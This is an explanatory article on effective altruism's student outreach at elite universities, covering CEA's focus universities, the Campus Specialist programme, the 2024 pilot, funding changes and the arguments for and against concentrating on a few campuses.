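# Effective altruism's focus on elite universities

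## Which universities were chosen and what support they received

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and to act on them through donations and careers. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and students at Oxford, and its members work mainly on global poverty, farm animal welfare, pandemics and the dangers of advanced AI. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. This view has led many to work in AI safety, the technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems.

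Many members of the effective altruism (EA) movement first encounter its ideas as students, often through a university group, which is a student-run club that sometimes has paid organisers. These groups typically offer an introductory course of readings and discussions (known in EA as an "intro fellowship"), along with talks, social events and one-to-one conversations about careers.

Two organisations largely decide what these groups receive. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences and online forum and supports its groups, including those at universities. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest funder of EA community building and a major funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy has partly funded CEA for many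 years, so neither is an independent source on the other's work. Nearly all public information about the programmes described here comes from these two organisations.

From about 2021, effective altruists focused much of their student outreach on a short list of prestigious universities, whose graduates they expected to gain unusual influence. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran its first programme of this kind until mid-2022 and began another in July 2024.

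### The focus universities of 2021

CEA's plans for 2021 mentioned "focus universities" without naming them. When a reader asked, CEA said the term covered 19 groups that it gave some additional support, and it named 16 universities. The numbers differ because some universities had more than one group, for example a separate one at a law school. Twelve of the 16 were in the United States: Harvard, Yale, Princeton, Columbia, Penn, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Caltech, Chicago, Georgetown and Swarthmore. The others were Oxford, Cambridge and the London School of Economics in the United Kingdom, and Hong Kong University. A later discussion among EA members counted 17 focus universities, 16 of them in the US or the UK.

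CEA chose mainly by a university's record of producing highly influential graduates, and gave Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists as its examples. It put some weight on four other things:

- university rankings
- location in a region whose global influence was growing fast
- the track record of the EA group already there
- the quality of that group's leaders

It published no weights or cut-off. The main criterion, which counts alumni who have won a Nobel prize or held high office, reflects where people studied mostly decades ago. The regional criterion added at most one university to the list, though it could have brought in more from India, Brazil or mainland China.

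At this stage the extra support was modest. Every EA group could already use CEA's online resources, apply for event funding, book calls with staff and ask for advice by message. Focus groups had additional calls and were the first to try some new programmes.

### The Campus Specialist programme

The difference grew much larger in the autumn of 2021, when CEA launched the Campus Specialist programme to hire full-time employees, each of whom would build up the EA group at a focus university. The programme replaced CEA's Community Building Grants for university organisers, and CEA openly acknowledged the problems with those grants. They lasted only a year at a time, and some funded only part-time work, which left organisers with a second job. Organisers were not CEA staff and had no obvious next step, and some feared losing both their income and their career if they didn't meet standards they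 found unclear.

CEA offered Campus Specialists at least two years of employment. Recruits with no work experience started on $66,900 to $80,000 in the US, depending on location, or £42,200 to £46,300 in the UK. They also received health insurance, flights to EA conferences and a £2,000 stipend for personal development, and could spend 30% of their working hours on other projects. If CEA had to end a contract early for poor performance, it promised six months' salary. Applicants did not need a degree from a focus university, although CEA thought recent graduates of the same campus had an advantage because they knew its culture and its friendly professors. Students could take paid internships, part-time alongside their degree or full-time during a break.

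The specialist was to create a "Campus Centre", a mature group with dozens of engaged students, its own office space and a team of full-time staff. CEA wanted at least a dozen such centres by 2024 and hoped each would help eight or more people a year start a career on the world's most important problems. It told applicants they might be managing a multi-million-dollar budget within three years. CEA measured success by the number of "highly engaged EAs", meaning people who understand EA principles, reason well and take significant action because of those principles, such as making a career plan.

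One reason for paying staff was continuity. A student club replaces its whole membership about every four years, and a salaried employee can keep it running through the turnover. Stanford's group had an unusually strong membership in 2015, became inactive in 2016 when people graduated and moved away, and then had one active member for a few years.

While CEA was recruiting specialists, a member of the programme's staff estimated that focus universities received around half of the groups team's attention and less than half of its grant money. The same team ran a broad programme for all university groups, whatever their ranking, with one lead and one supporting colleague. It was also starting an accelerator for about 20 new groups, and its grants to city and national groups had recently been paying for the equivalent of ten full-time organisers. Still, spending half of its attention on some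 19 groups was a heavy concentration for a team that hoped to support more than 200 universities.

### Why CEA stopped in 2022

CEA closed the programme in mid-2022, less than a year after it began, along with the internships and its other special support for focus universities. The head of its groups team said the main reason was organisational focus. Over the previous year, the team had tried to serve advanced groups at focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups, which all had different needs. Demand for basic services at focus universities, such as calls and funding applications, had more than tripled. The head had spent much of their own time on hiring and too little on visiting campuses.

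CEA also thought it was doing the other two jobs better. The accelerator had supported 32 new groups, whose organisers rated it 9.1 out of 10, and satisfaction among the city and national grantees had risen sharply. CEA judged its work at the focus universities "good but not excellent". It had built the Campus Specialist programme partly because organisers said they wanted more management and more stable careers, but found that weekly remote management calls helped less than it had hoped. Some of its staff wanted to do work that didn't fit well in a groups team, such as recruiting people directly into AI safety.

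Two small surveys from January 2022 support this judgement. In one, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated 13 kinds of CEA support and 8 kinds of support from others on a scale from 1 to 7. The others included Open Philanthropy staff and Lightcone, an organisation that runs events and offices for the community. CEA's services averaged 4.2, and support from others averaged 5.1. In the other survey, organisers of younger groups at focus universities gave CEA 4.8 and the rest 5.4.

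CEA did not publish the number of respondents, but it did publish total scores for the first survey, 246 points for its own services and 201 for the others. Dividing these by the average scores gives about 59 and 39 individual ratings, which suggests very few respondents, possibly as few as five. CEA also split its own services into narrower categories than other people's, which may have lowered its average, and some of the events it asked about were not meant for such experienced organisers. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that a handful of well-supported organisers found CEA's services less useful than the others. They don't show whether paying full-time staff at these universities was a good idea, because CEA asked only about services and did not measure any effects on students.

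CEA described the end of the Campus Specialists as a tactical shift in where the funding came from, "not a signal about impact", and said that it, Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund (a smaller grantmaker within the movement) were as keen as before on work at focus universities. It also worried that its presence had discouraged others from experimenting there. The closure came some months before the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, so the cuts that followed the collapse do not explain it.

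### Funding for organisers at any university

Two new Open Philanthropy schemes replaced the money. The University Organizer Fellowship paid part-time and full-time organisers of groups concerned with EA, longtermism, rationality or related topics at any university, and covered their groups' expenses. The Century Fellowship was a selective two-year award of more than $100,000 a year for promising people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future. Open Philanthropy intended it partly for the strongest Campus Specialist applicants. The EA Infrastructure Fund then announced in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* that it was referring most university applicants to the University Organizer Fellowship or to CEA, which left Open Philanthropy as the main funder of organisers' time.

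This meant that, on paper, pay was no longer limited to organisers at a short list of universities. An organiser in Manila or Warsaw could now apply to the same fund as one at Harvard. But open eligibility does not guarantee an even spread of grants, and the funder still held the same view of where the most promising students were.

CEA moved towards supporting beginners. In a strategy note written between the two periods when it concentrated on selected universities, it described its university work as scalable support: training and mentoring for new organisers, a shared library of materials, and the University Group Accelerator Program, which helped students start a group or revive a fading one. CEA acknowledged that it offered little to groups past the early stage. It listed "Seed groups at important universities" only among the things it would like to see happen but lacked the capacity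 to do.

### The ten pilot universities

The return to a short list began in July 2024, and CEA announced it publicly at the end of October. By then, 15 organisers from 10 groups were taking part. The groups were at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Penn, Oxford and Cambridge, all of which had been on the 2021 list of 16. Princeton, Caltech, Georgetown, Swarthmore, the London School of Economics and Hong Kong were no longer included. Hong Kong had been the only university on the 2021 list outside the US and the UK.

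CEA now used "top universities" to mean those where, year after year, an unusually large proportion of graduates go on to be influential as leaders, thinkers or philanthropists. This definition is based on the share of a university's students who meet a given bar. Ranking universities by the number who meet it can give a different order, because a very large university may have more such students than a small one but a lower share.

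The pilot was an enlarged version of something that CEA already offered to everyone. Its Organizer Support Program is a three-week mentoring scheme, extended to a full semester for many participants, and in 2024 it took in 189 organisers from 34 countries. The pilot version differed from it in a few ways:

- Mentoring began in July rather than late August, and was more intensive.
- Organisers met in Boston in August for a retreat to plan the semester.
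- A workshop after a Boston conference in November dealt with keeping students involved once they had finished the introductory course, the point at which many drift away.

The programme offered no salaries or offices and was light compared with the Campus Centres of 2021, though CEA mentioned dedicated campus spaces and larger grants as later possibilities. CEA's ambition had barely changed. By June 2027 each group was to produce eight or more highly engaged people a year, the same target CEA had set for the Campus Centres. CEA also wanted each group to see 50 or more students through the introductory course and send 15 to 20 members to EA conferences. Perhaps with Stanford in mind, it also asked for written handover procedures and for a clear succession plan at seven or more of the ten groups.

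CEA wanted these groups to be "principles-first", meaning they would teach general ideas, such as impartiality and attention to the scale of a problem, and let students decide which cause to work on. CEA contrasted them with single-cause groups, such as those focused on AI safety, which were by then thriving on many campuses.

Joris Pijpers, who ran CEA's University Groups Team, estimated in a personal comment under the announcement that from May to the end of October 2024 the team had spent about 20% of its staff time on the pilot and at least 30% on broad support. The team had three members, a student working about half-time and two assistants. The 20% is not directly comparable with the "around half" of the earlier period, because that figure described a larger team which also looked after city and national groups, but the pilot was plainly the smaller commitment. Each organiser in the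 pilot still received much more staff time than one in the ordinary mentoring programme, roughly eight times as much if each share is divided by the number of organisers in the matching programme. This calculation is crude, since broad support also includes work for people outside the mentoring programme.

### The pilot since 2024

CEA meant the first year as a start and immediately advertised for someone to lead the work. The advertisement, *Strategy Lead*, gave a goal of thriving groups at the top 20 or so universities by 2027, compared with at least ten in the announcement. In December 2024, the Uni Groups Team (2024) said in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* that it would not run its usual winter retreat for organisers or its summer internship. It thought both were relatively valuable, but it had fewer than three full-time staff and wanted to spend the time on the Organizer Support Program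 and the pilot.

In March 2025 the pilot became part of a larger plan, when CEA's chief executive and chief of staff published *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026. *Stewardship* explained that CEA had deliberately put growth aside during 2024 while it cut spending by $5.9 million (24%) and rebuilt its staff. CEA would now try to enlarge the movement again, in what the strategy called the first concerted effort to do so since FTX. It also planned to repair EA's public reputation, find more donors and strengthen CEA itself. *Stewardship* presented the pilot universities as an early success in growth, since all ten groups had received more applications for their introductory courses than a year before. The job of leading the pilot was still vacant.

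A year later, the pilot was running and was a priority for CEA. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, reported in February that participation in CEA's programmes had grown by 20 to 25% during 2025, against a target of 7.5 to 10%. They named the pilot as an example of a "talent-dense" programme in which CEA had invested even though it added few people to the headline totals. Several pilot groups, including Stanford's, had needed reviving. CEA's announcement of the pilot had cited Stanford's group in 2020 as a model for others, so the group had apparently flourished and faded for a second time within a decade. This suggests that the benefits of such investment may not last long after the people who made a group good have graduated.

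By then the two kinds of support had separate staff. CEA's *Program Manager, Global Groups*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 18 February 2026, describes the new manager as working alongside a separate Pilot Universities team. The Organizer Support Program reached 223 organisers in 50 countries in 2025, more than in 2024, so the broader work had not shrunk to make room for the pilot. But the broader work was less settled than the pilot. The new manager would have to work out which groups worldwide CEA should serve at all, and CEA admitted that it had not yet perfected a form of support that works at scale.

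### Who pays organisers now

Responsibility for the funding changed again as the pilot was starting. Open Philanthropy (2024) announced on 10 December 2024 that it would take no further applications from EA groups after the end of the month and would pass this work back to CEA. It also closed its stipends to new undergraduate applicants, for groups of every kind, which it called a difficult decision. Its surveys of organisers had found that stipends produced a substantive, though not enormous, increase in motivation, self-reported effectiveness and hours worked, and that a few people could not have organised without them. But organisers also reported that fellow students mildly to moderately disapproved of the payments, and such pay is unusual in other student societies. A reader in the discussion quoted a passage from the funder's website that put the typical undergraduate rate at $21 to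 $27 an hour in the US and £15 to £19 in the UK.

CEA did not replace the stipends. CEA (2024) said on the same day that it would cover group expenses and that it had taken over the pay of the two full-time EA university organisers during the summer. Three years earlier, it had planned for a team of full-time staff at each of a dozen universities. CEA did not yet have a scheme for part-time organisers, but it promised to look into one during 2025. One student, the only organiser of her group, replied that her part-time grant had been the most important single factor in allowing her to set it up.

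As of October 2026, the rules in CEA's *Group Support Grants* still exclude payment for anyone's time. The grants can cover books, snacks, posters, room hire and the occasional retreat, but not co-working space. By default, a small group can expect $400 to $1,500 a year and a large one $4,500 to $9,000, adjusted for the local cost of living. For salaries, CEA refers applicants to a list of other funders. Some organizers may still receive part-time pay, because CEA's *Important announcement for groups* (2025), a notice about a pause in payments, mentions stipends for some participants in the Organizer Support Program. Most students who run an EA group, at a pilot university or elsewhere, are now unpaid.

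AI safety groups have a different funder from EA groups. Open Philanthropy kept responsibility for them when it gave up responsibility for the EA groups in December 2024, then transferred them in 2025 to Kairos, an organisation that supports student AI safety groups. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes a single programme that funds and mentors the groups' organisers. According to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding*, the funder's own scheme for student groups closed on 22 July 2025, although organisations with full-time staff can still apply for money to run student programmes.

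## The case for concentrating on a few universities

CEA and its main funder thought that a small organisation does more good by helping a few student groups a lot than by helping many groups a little. Their argument runs from four premises to a conclusion:

1. A small share of people have most of the impact.
2. An unusually large share of the students at a few universities will be among them.
3. Students are at an age when people are still open to new values and careers.
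4. Organisers, staff time and money are scarce.
5. An extra hour of outreach therefore achieves most at those few universities.

### Unequal impact

Effective altruists generally believe that the best charities do many times more good per dollar than ordinary ones. *EA is elitist. Should it stay that way?*, a 2016 essay on the movement's forum, applied the same idea to people, arguing that wealth, talent and influence are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of the total. Bill Gates then had about $79 billion and the median American had $44,900, so the movement would need more than a million ordinary Americans to match what Gates could give. The essay estimated that Hillary Clinton had at least ten times as much influence as the average American. It concluded that EA organisations should worry less about how many people they recruited and more about how effective those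 people were.

One reader objected that the richest 1% of Americans earn only a little over 10% of income after tax, although another replied that they own 43% of the wealth. A third argued that recruiting someone like Clinton or Angela Merkel would take far more effort than recruiting an ordinary person, so each hour spent might achieve no more.

Student outreach largely avoids this last problem, because a future head of government is much easier to meet at 19 than in office. But nobody knows which 19-year-old will become one. The argument therefore depends both on impact being unequal and on a student's university being a reasonable guide to their later impact. The 2016 essay did not claim the latter. It suggested that researchers find out which attributes predict effectiveness, and it never mentioned recruiting at particular universities.

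It is also unclear how much people's performance varies in the jobs that EA organisations want to fill. Pinsent (2023), in *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, asked why the movement would hold out for the top 0.1% of people when it could have the top 1%. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that in many fields the world's best expert probably achieves far more than ten people at the 90th percentile. He said that in philosophy rare breakthroughs matter and typical research has very little value, and he presumed that funders see AI safety research the same way. Pinsent thought this was true only in special cases. If ability follows a bell curve, the top 0.1% of researchers, grantmakers and operations staff may be only slightly better than the top 1%.

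Both could be right, since they had different jobs in mind. A movement that mainly needs a few very original researchers has a good reason to be selective, but one that needs many competent staff, donors or voters has less reason. Joel Tan, a colleague of Pinsent's, cited mass outreach as work where doubling the number of staff doubles the output, while doubling their salaries to attract better people does not.

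### Concentration, age and scarcity

When CEA launched the Campus Specialist programme in 2021, it wrote, without giving a source for the number, that hundreds of thousands of talented, ambitious and altruistic people were studying at the world's top universities. It also quoted Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who thought these universities might be the best place in the world to recruit people to EA. She knew of nowhere else with "such a density of extremely gifted people" and people who would later be influential, at the age when they take on new values. She generally advised strong community builders to do this work even if they could otherwise donate more than $500,000 a year.

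Zabel was speaking from a longtermist perspective. Her view carries some weight because she had made tens of millions of dollars of grants in this area, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even strong concentration at top universities would leave many exceptional people elsewhere. Buhl, for example, found a fair amount of concentration among Turing Award winners and founders of companies worth over $10 billion, but most of them had not attended a top US university.

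The premise about age has some support. In an Open Philanthropy survey of people selected for their promising careers, respondents had on average first heard of EA ideas at about college age. CEA added that university is the last time most people seriously consider so many careers. But the argument about age applies equally to students at universities that CEA did not choose. It supports working with students instead of, say, mid-career professionals, but doesn't help to decide between Harvard and the University of Texas.

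On scarcity, CEA quoted a memo by Buck Shlegeris, then a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund and chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Shlegeris thought that if a student could organise a group, did not hate the work and attended "a suitable school", there was an 80% chance that the best use of their time at university included at least a full year's worth of organising. He limited this claim to groups with less than the equivalent of two full-time organisers. CEA's plan for a team of full-time staff on each campus exceeded that limit.

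Shlegeris's limit matters because where the next hour should go depends not only on scarcity but also on how quickly the returns fall as a group receives more help. Even if Harvard is the best place for the first hour of outreach, later hours may do more good elsewhere, because the first organiser at a university may start a group that would not otherwise exist, while the fourth may add only a few more events.

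The argument also makes the unstated assumption that students at these universities are about as willing as others to devote their careers to doing good. The EA Forum essay *On elitism in EA* points out that prestige doesn't select for altruism, but accepts that recruiters can look for it. If banks and consultancies have already won over many of the most talented students, these universities may still produce few recruits.

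### CEA's value estimate

When CEA advertised the Campus Specialist jobs, it said it thought the best specialists would each help about ten people a year go on to very valuable work. It estimated the total value of each year's ten graduates at around $80 million.

CEA assumed that each graduate would add $2 million of value a year for 40 years. It used a discount rate of 20%, so that value arriving a year later counts for about one-sixth less. The sum is:

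10 × $2 million × (1 − 1.2⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.2 ≈ $100 million

This version assumes the benefits begin within a year. Delaying them by another year reduces the result to about $83 million, close to CEA's figure. CEA said the true value was lower because some of the graduates would have found EA without the specialist. It expected this adjustment to reduce the impact "several-fold" but did not choose a number.

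The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The last three rows start from CEA's $80 million.

| Assumption | Value of one year's ten graduates |
|---|---|
| CEA's inputs, with benefits beginning within a year | about $100 million |
| The same, one year later | about $83 million |
| CEA's published figure, before the counterfactual adjustment | about $80 million |
| Only one graduate in five would not have found EA anyway | $16 million |
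| Each graduate adds $200,000 a year, not $2 million | $8 million |
| Both of these changes | $1.6 million |

CEA told applicants that a specialist could create "tens of millions of dollars" of value a year. If that means at least $20 million, the claim holds only if adjusting for what would have happened anyway reduces the estimated value by no more than a factor of four.

Even $1.6 million is about 20 times a specialist's starting salary, so the estimate is a fairly strong reason to pay one good organiser. The case for building a Campus Centre is weaker, because a centre costing $2 million a year would lose money on the most pessimistic assumptions.

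The $2 million a year is the input with the least support. The number of graduates had some basis in experience, since CEA believed that top campuses were already producing eight to ten such people a year, before any counterfactual adjustment. The $2 million came from a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation within the movement, that a person in one of the most impactful roles creates "millions of dollars" of value a year. CEA applied this to all ten graduates. But if impact is as heavy-tailed as the argument assumes, most of the ten will create far less value than people in the top roles, and the average will depend on whether the group includes one or two exceptional people.

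The $2 million is also meant to exclude what the graduate would have achieved without EA. CEA accepted that the people it missed while Stanford's group was inactive were probably doing "exciting, impactful things" anyway, though it thought they could have done much better. Excluding this value matters more at universities whose graduates are more successful without help.

At the estimate's 20% discount rate, about 84% of the value comes in the first ten years, and anything a graduate achieves 25 years after leaving university counts for only about 1% of its undiscounted value. Yet most of the famous alumni whose careers guided CEA's choice of focus universities became influential in middle age or later. The estimate makes more sense if graduates are expected to do important work in their twenties and early thirties. A discount rate of 5% would give much more weight to later careers and raise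 the total to about $343 million.

The most serious gap is that CEA made no such estimate for any other kind of university. Its figures support paying organisers, but they cannot show that an organiser does more good at Yale than at a large public university. As an invented example, suppose ten Yale students a year become highly engaged, but eight would have found EA anyway. A public university that produces only five would do just as well if three would have found it anyway. CEA would need real figures for both kinds of university to justify its choice.

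### Two versions of the argument

Zabel mentioned both "extremely gifted people" and people who will become very influential. These groups correspond to two different reasons to recruit at elite universities. The first is that students there are more able. The second is that these students will hold more power, whatever their ability, because employers favour their degrees and they know other people who will be powerful.

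Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who took part in Pinsent's discussion, argued from his own teaching experience that ability matters. He had taught a course on the psychology of EA four times at a large American state university. Of about 80 students, he thought only three to five could compete for EA research jobs or do public outreach well, and he guessed that most of them had an IQ above 135. Students at a more selective university in China, the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, understood the ideas much more easily, although they knew less about Western charity.

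Pinsent suspected that Miller had seen a talent for EA ideas and mistaken it for general intelligence. Miller agreed this was a legitimate concern, since he had judged his students' intelligence mostly from their essays and class discussions. He also called the comparison with China weak evidence. His experience suggests that some students take to EA much more readily than others, but it does not support focusing on a short list of famous universities. Miller himself thought the movement should also look for students at large state universities.

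The argument from power does not require elite students to be cleverer than others. David Nash, another participant, said that EA exists for the people and animals it helps, and that those with the most money and influence should give the most back. CEA's 2024 definition of a top university also fits this argument, since it refers to the proportion of graduates who become influential. Tan doubted that elite selection finds the most able people, because so many of them grow up in poorer countries and never reach these universities. This is a good objection to the argument from ability, but it does little to weaken the argument from power.

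The two versions would lead CEA to different universities. To find the most able students, it could look at entrance exams and competitions in subjects that matter for EA work. This would favour Caltech, MIT, whose students dominate the Putnam mathematics competition, and universities abroad with very hard entrance exams, such as the Indian Institutes of Technology. To find future leaders, it would do better to look at where governments, large companies and foundations recruit. This would favour Georgetown, the London School of Economics, and universities such as Sciences Po in Paris that educate much of their country's political class. CEA left Caltech, Georgetown and the London School of Economics out of the pilot. Most of the ten universities it kept are strong candidates on either version, so it is hard to tell from the list which version CEA found more convincing.

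The right choice also depends on what graduates are supposed to do. CEA hoped they would go into "technical AI safety, alternative meat research, and biosecurity policy". For the two kinds of research, ability probably matters more than connections. A well-connected Oxford graduate who joins a small research organisation may make little use of the advantages that made Oxford attractive. In policy work, the degree and the contacts remain useful throughout a career.

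### The moderate version

Joris Pijpers of CEA made a more modest argument for extra support in October 2024, in a personal comment on the pilot. He thought that since some people have outsized resources, EA should try to inspire them to use those resources well. But he was sad that a small fraction of the population had so much more opportunity to shape the world. He wrote that most of the talented people whom EA would want "are just not at these few institutions", and that poverty or a lack of education might prevent many talented and altruistic people from ever acting on their motivation.

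He concluded that CEA should spend some of its additional effort on the top universities now that its support for other groups was firmly in place. He also wanted to find out which parts of the pilot would work elsewhere, and said this aim distinguished the pilot from CEA's earlier work with top universities. He looked forward to spending more of his time on the broader support once someone else was running the pilot.

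This version is easier to defend because it requires only that the next hour of staff time does more good at the ten universities than elsewhere, not that most of the best people are there. Anything CEA learns from the pilot that helps other groups is a further benefit. But the argument doesn't show how much extra support is enough. The pilot's share of staff time, about 20%, could be too high or too low, depending on returns that CEA had not published.

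The argument also depends on the broader support remaining strong. The Uni Groups Team made cuts to its other programmes in December 2024, which suggests that the two kinds of work were still competing for staff. But the broader work grew in 2025, when attendance at its groups' introductory events rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500, according to Li and colleagues.

CEA's more recent defence of the pilot has been brief. In *Building sustainable momentum* (February 2026), CEA said its main aim was to increase the number of people in the later stages of involvement, because they best reflect the impact EA has already had, while people at earlier stages represent only potential impact. On this view, the pilot can be worthwhile despite its small numbers. CEA also reported that staffing and recruitment were still its biggest bottlenecks, although it had grown from 42 to 66 staff in a year, so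 the premise about scarcity still has some support. But CEA acknowledged in the same report that it needed better evaluation to judge its "marginal return on investment", which it would have to know to decide where to spend the next hour.

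## The case for a longer and different list of universities

Some critics accept the aim of finding students who could have an unusually large impact, but think CEA's list misses most of them. They want more support for large public universities, universities outside the US and the UK, and universities with one outstanding department but an ordinary overall ranking.

### Large public universities

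The simplest argument is that groups at larger universities could reach more students. Lemien (2022), in *Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?*, compared the eight Ivy League universities, which had about 63,000 undergraduates, with the eight most populous universities in the US top 50, which had about 287,000. An EA group could therefore reach some 8,000 students at a typical Ivy League university, or 36,000 at a place like Ohio State, Texas, Florida or Purdue. He called this a rough idea that he had written up in half an hour. He suggested that if 80% of support went to the Ivy League, CEA might reduce that to 60% and try out groups at a couple of large universities for a few years.

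His argument relies on headcount, the number of suitable students at a university, whereas CEA's definition of a top university relies on density, the share of students who are suitable. Which one matters more depends on how an organiser finds people. Suppose that 10% of Harvard's roughly 5,000 undergraduates, or 500 people, would suit EA. Ohio State, with 46,000, would have about as many if 1.1% of its students did. But an organiser who could get the attention of only 2,000 students on either campus would find 200 suitable people at Harvard and 22 at Ohio State. In practice the gap would be smaller, because students who like EA ideas are more likely to notice a poster or apply for a course.

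Marcel D, who had run an EA group at the University of Mississippi, replied to Lemien that an organiser's reach does not grow in proportion to the size of the campus. More clubs, fraternities and sororities compete for attention at a large university, and an organiser at a campus five times the size does not have five times as many friends to invite. He also guessed that students inclined towards EA were 5 to 20 times as common at prestigious universities as at most middle-tier ones. Lemien's eight large universities have about 4.6 times as many undergraduates as the Ivy League, so even a fivefold difference would give the Ivy League slightly more suitable students in total. But Lemien's eight all rank well above the middle tier, so the real difference may be smaller than that. Marcel still thought that some universities with more than 30,000 undergraduates were probably worth trying, partly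 because their students come from more varied backgrounds.

Honours colleges, which are selective programmes within larger universities, could make the search easier. Several EA Forum users suggested them when CEA announced the Campus Specialist programme in 2021. One, who had studied at Penn State and Princeton, said that students at Penn State's honours college had similar test scores to Princeton's, and that the college had about half as many undergraduates. An organiser there could focus on a few thousand students the university had already selected, much as at a small private college.

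Another supporter of the idea thought EA would also face less competition for these students, because banks and consultancies recruit heavily at famous private universities. But some of these firms had noticed the honours colleges too. In 2017 Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, told 250 students at Macaulay Honors College, part of New York's public university system, that the bank would no longer recruit only from the same 30 or 40 universities. He said its motive was self-interest, not generosity. This shows that one very selective employer expected to find good recruits there, though a bank, unlike a student group, can interview thousands of applicants.

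### National and state sorting

A related argument is that private US universities select students from the whole country, while each state's leading public university, often called its flagship, attracts many of the strongest students who want to stay near home or can't afford private fees. For example, Rice, a private university in Houston, ranks higher than the University of Texas at Austin, but a forum commenter pointed out that Austin has about ten times as many students and costs Texans some $40,000 a year less. Bright Texans therefore have good reasons to choose Austin, while Rice fills many of its places with students from other states.

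CEA's list mainly covers the national competition. Berkeley was the only US state university among the 2021 focus universities and is the only one in the pilot. The commenter wanted organised EA outreach at the top public university in most of the 50 states.

The usual reply is that CEA does not have the staff. Fifty flagships would be five times as many campuses as the pilot covers, and in December 2024 the team had fewer than three full-time employees. Another forum user calculated that if the ten most productive universities accounted for a third of very successful people, and the next 90 for another third, each of the ten would produce nine times as many as each of the 90. He concluded that outreach at the other universities should cost less per campus, for example by giving away books. These arguments support cheaper help for the flagships, but they do not justify ignoring them.

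### What organisers found at three public universities

Marcel's doubts came from his own attempt to build an effective altruism group at the University of Mississippi, which has around 20,000 undergraduates. He started the group in 2019 and spent roughly five to ten hours a week on it for most of the first semester. He put up flyers, posted in group chats, ran a stall at the freshers' fair, held information sessions and asked lecturers to email their departments. The honours college put the group in its newsletter. He spoke briefly to classes with 150 to 200 students in total, mostly in philosophy and ethics, and persuaded the university to pay for pizza. He also wrote an article for a student publication because its editor promised to come to a meeting in return. About half of the regular attendees came from the debating club. He never found a co-organiser, and the group could not keep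 up its attendance into a second semester.

He gave several reasons not to read too much into this. He thought he might have been a poor organiser. He had only three semesters left at the university and was busy with his thesis for two of them. The person who had promised to help dropped out, and the pandemic began the semester after he started. His comparison with the Ivy League relied on what other organisers had told him. He had also not heard of EA's introductory courses, which later became the main way for groups to find members. His experience is good evidence that posters, talks and free food did not work at Mississippi, but weak evidence about what a group with a course and a mentor could do there.

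The group at Georgia Tech, a public university in Atlanta, did much better. *Starting an EA uni group is simple and effective*, an account by the group's founder, reports that it grew from one organiser to 17 organisers and course leaders in about a year. Fifty people took its introductory course in the first nine months, and another 50 took it in the spring of 2022. About seven of the first 50 seriously planned to use EA principles to choose their careers, although the founder warned against counting all seven as real career changes caused by the group. The founder had expected to fail because of being unusually quiet, but had taken part in the first version of CEA's accelerator for new groups. Georgia Tech is also much harder to get into than Mississippi, which may explain some of the difference. But the same account reports 10 to 25 participants in the first semester at three other new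 groups, including one at Brigham Young University–Idaho, which admits nearly everyone who applies.

Purdue, a state university in Indiana, was one of the eight on Lemien's list. *Lessons learned from running EA Purdue*, by two of the group's organisers, describes how the group grew from 4 regular members to between 15 and 20 in the autumn of 2024. Thirty people signed up for the introductory course and 12 finished it, compared with two out of four a year earlier. The ten groups in CEA's pilot averaged about 11 graduates each in all of 2024, so Purdue matched them in one semester with only the ordinary mentoring programme. However, organisers are more likely to write about a good semester than a bad one.

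The Purdue account also supports some of Marcel's points. One organiser was already friends with about a fifth of the members, which suggests that personal contacts matter even on a very large campus. The group had little success with departmental emails, which the Georgia Tech founder strongly recommended. Two professors were willing to give academic credit for finishing the course, but an Indiana law on political neutrality prevented it. The organisers believed that, of the things they could control, their own time and effort limited the group most, and that many groups die because of poor handovers between generations of organisers. If they are right, the choice of campus matters less than either side assumes, and CEA should choose mainly by the quality of the organiser.

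### Students outside the US and the UK

A list of mostly American and British universities sets a higher bar for students from other countries. A British student can apply to Oxford as easily as to any other British university, while a German or French student has to apply abroad, usually in a second language and often at greater expense. Many who are good enough never try. CEA therefore spends money more readily on a British student than on an equally able German one, even though it never intended to prefer either.

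The critic who made this argument in 2021 suggested ETH Zurich, Toronto, the National University of Singapore, Copenhagen, Melbourne, British Columbia and Sweden's Karolinska Institute. At first he also argued that university rankings favour English-speaking countries. He mostly withdrew that claim after finding that the Shanghai ranking, which he had thought less biased, put just as many American and British universities at the top. His main argument is about who can realistically attend these universities, so it does not depend on the rankings.

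The main reply is that some countries have no equivalent of Harvard. Participants in the discussion said that universities in Australia and Germany differ little in prestige and that the most promising students there are spread across many campuses. One Australian said that no university there is hard to get into for a basic arts degree. A full-time organiser at any one German university would therefore meet fewer exceptional students than a colleague at Oxford.

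This is a fair reason not to build a large campus centre in Germany, but it does not apply to countries with a clear hierarchy. France selects very strictly for its *grandes écoles*, and ETH Zurich and the National University of Singapore attract strong students from abroad. Germany and Australia seemed to have many EA members for their population, so a flat university system had not stopped the movement from growing there. In countries with flat systems, funding a national organisation or online courses probably makes more sense than picking one campus.

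Critics also asked why CEA would hire specialists only for focus universities if its main difficulty was finding good candidates, since a talented organiser in Zurich or São Paulo might not be able to move to Boston. CEA answered that most focus universities still had no specialist, so qualified people would not run out of openings. That answer applies to organisers who can move, but many cannot because of visas, families or degree courses.

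### Strong departments

A general ranking can also hide large differences between a university's departments. The University of Illinois at Urbana–Champaign ranks below every Ivy League university overall, but it is stronger than most of them in computer science. In Germany, the University of Bonn stands out for mathematics. If CEA mainly wants future AI researchers, it could choose computer science departments instead of whole universities.

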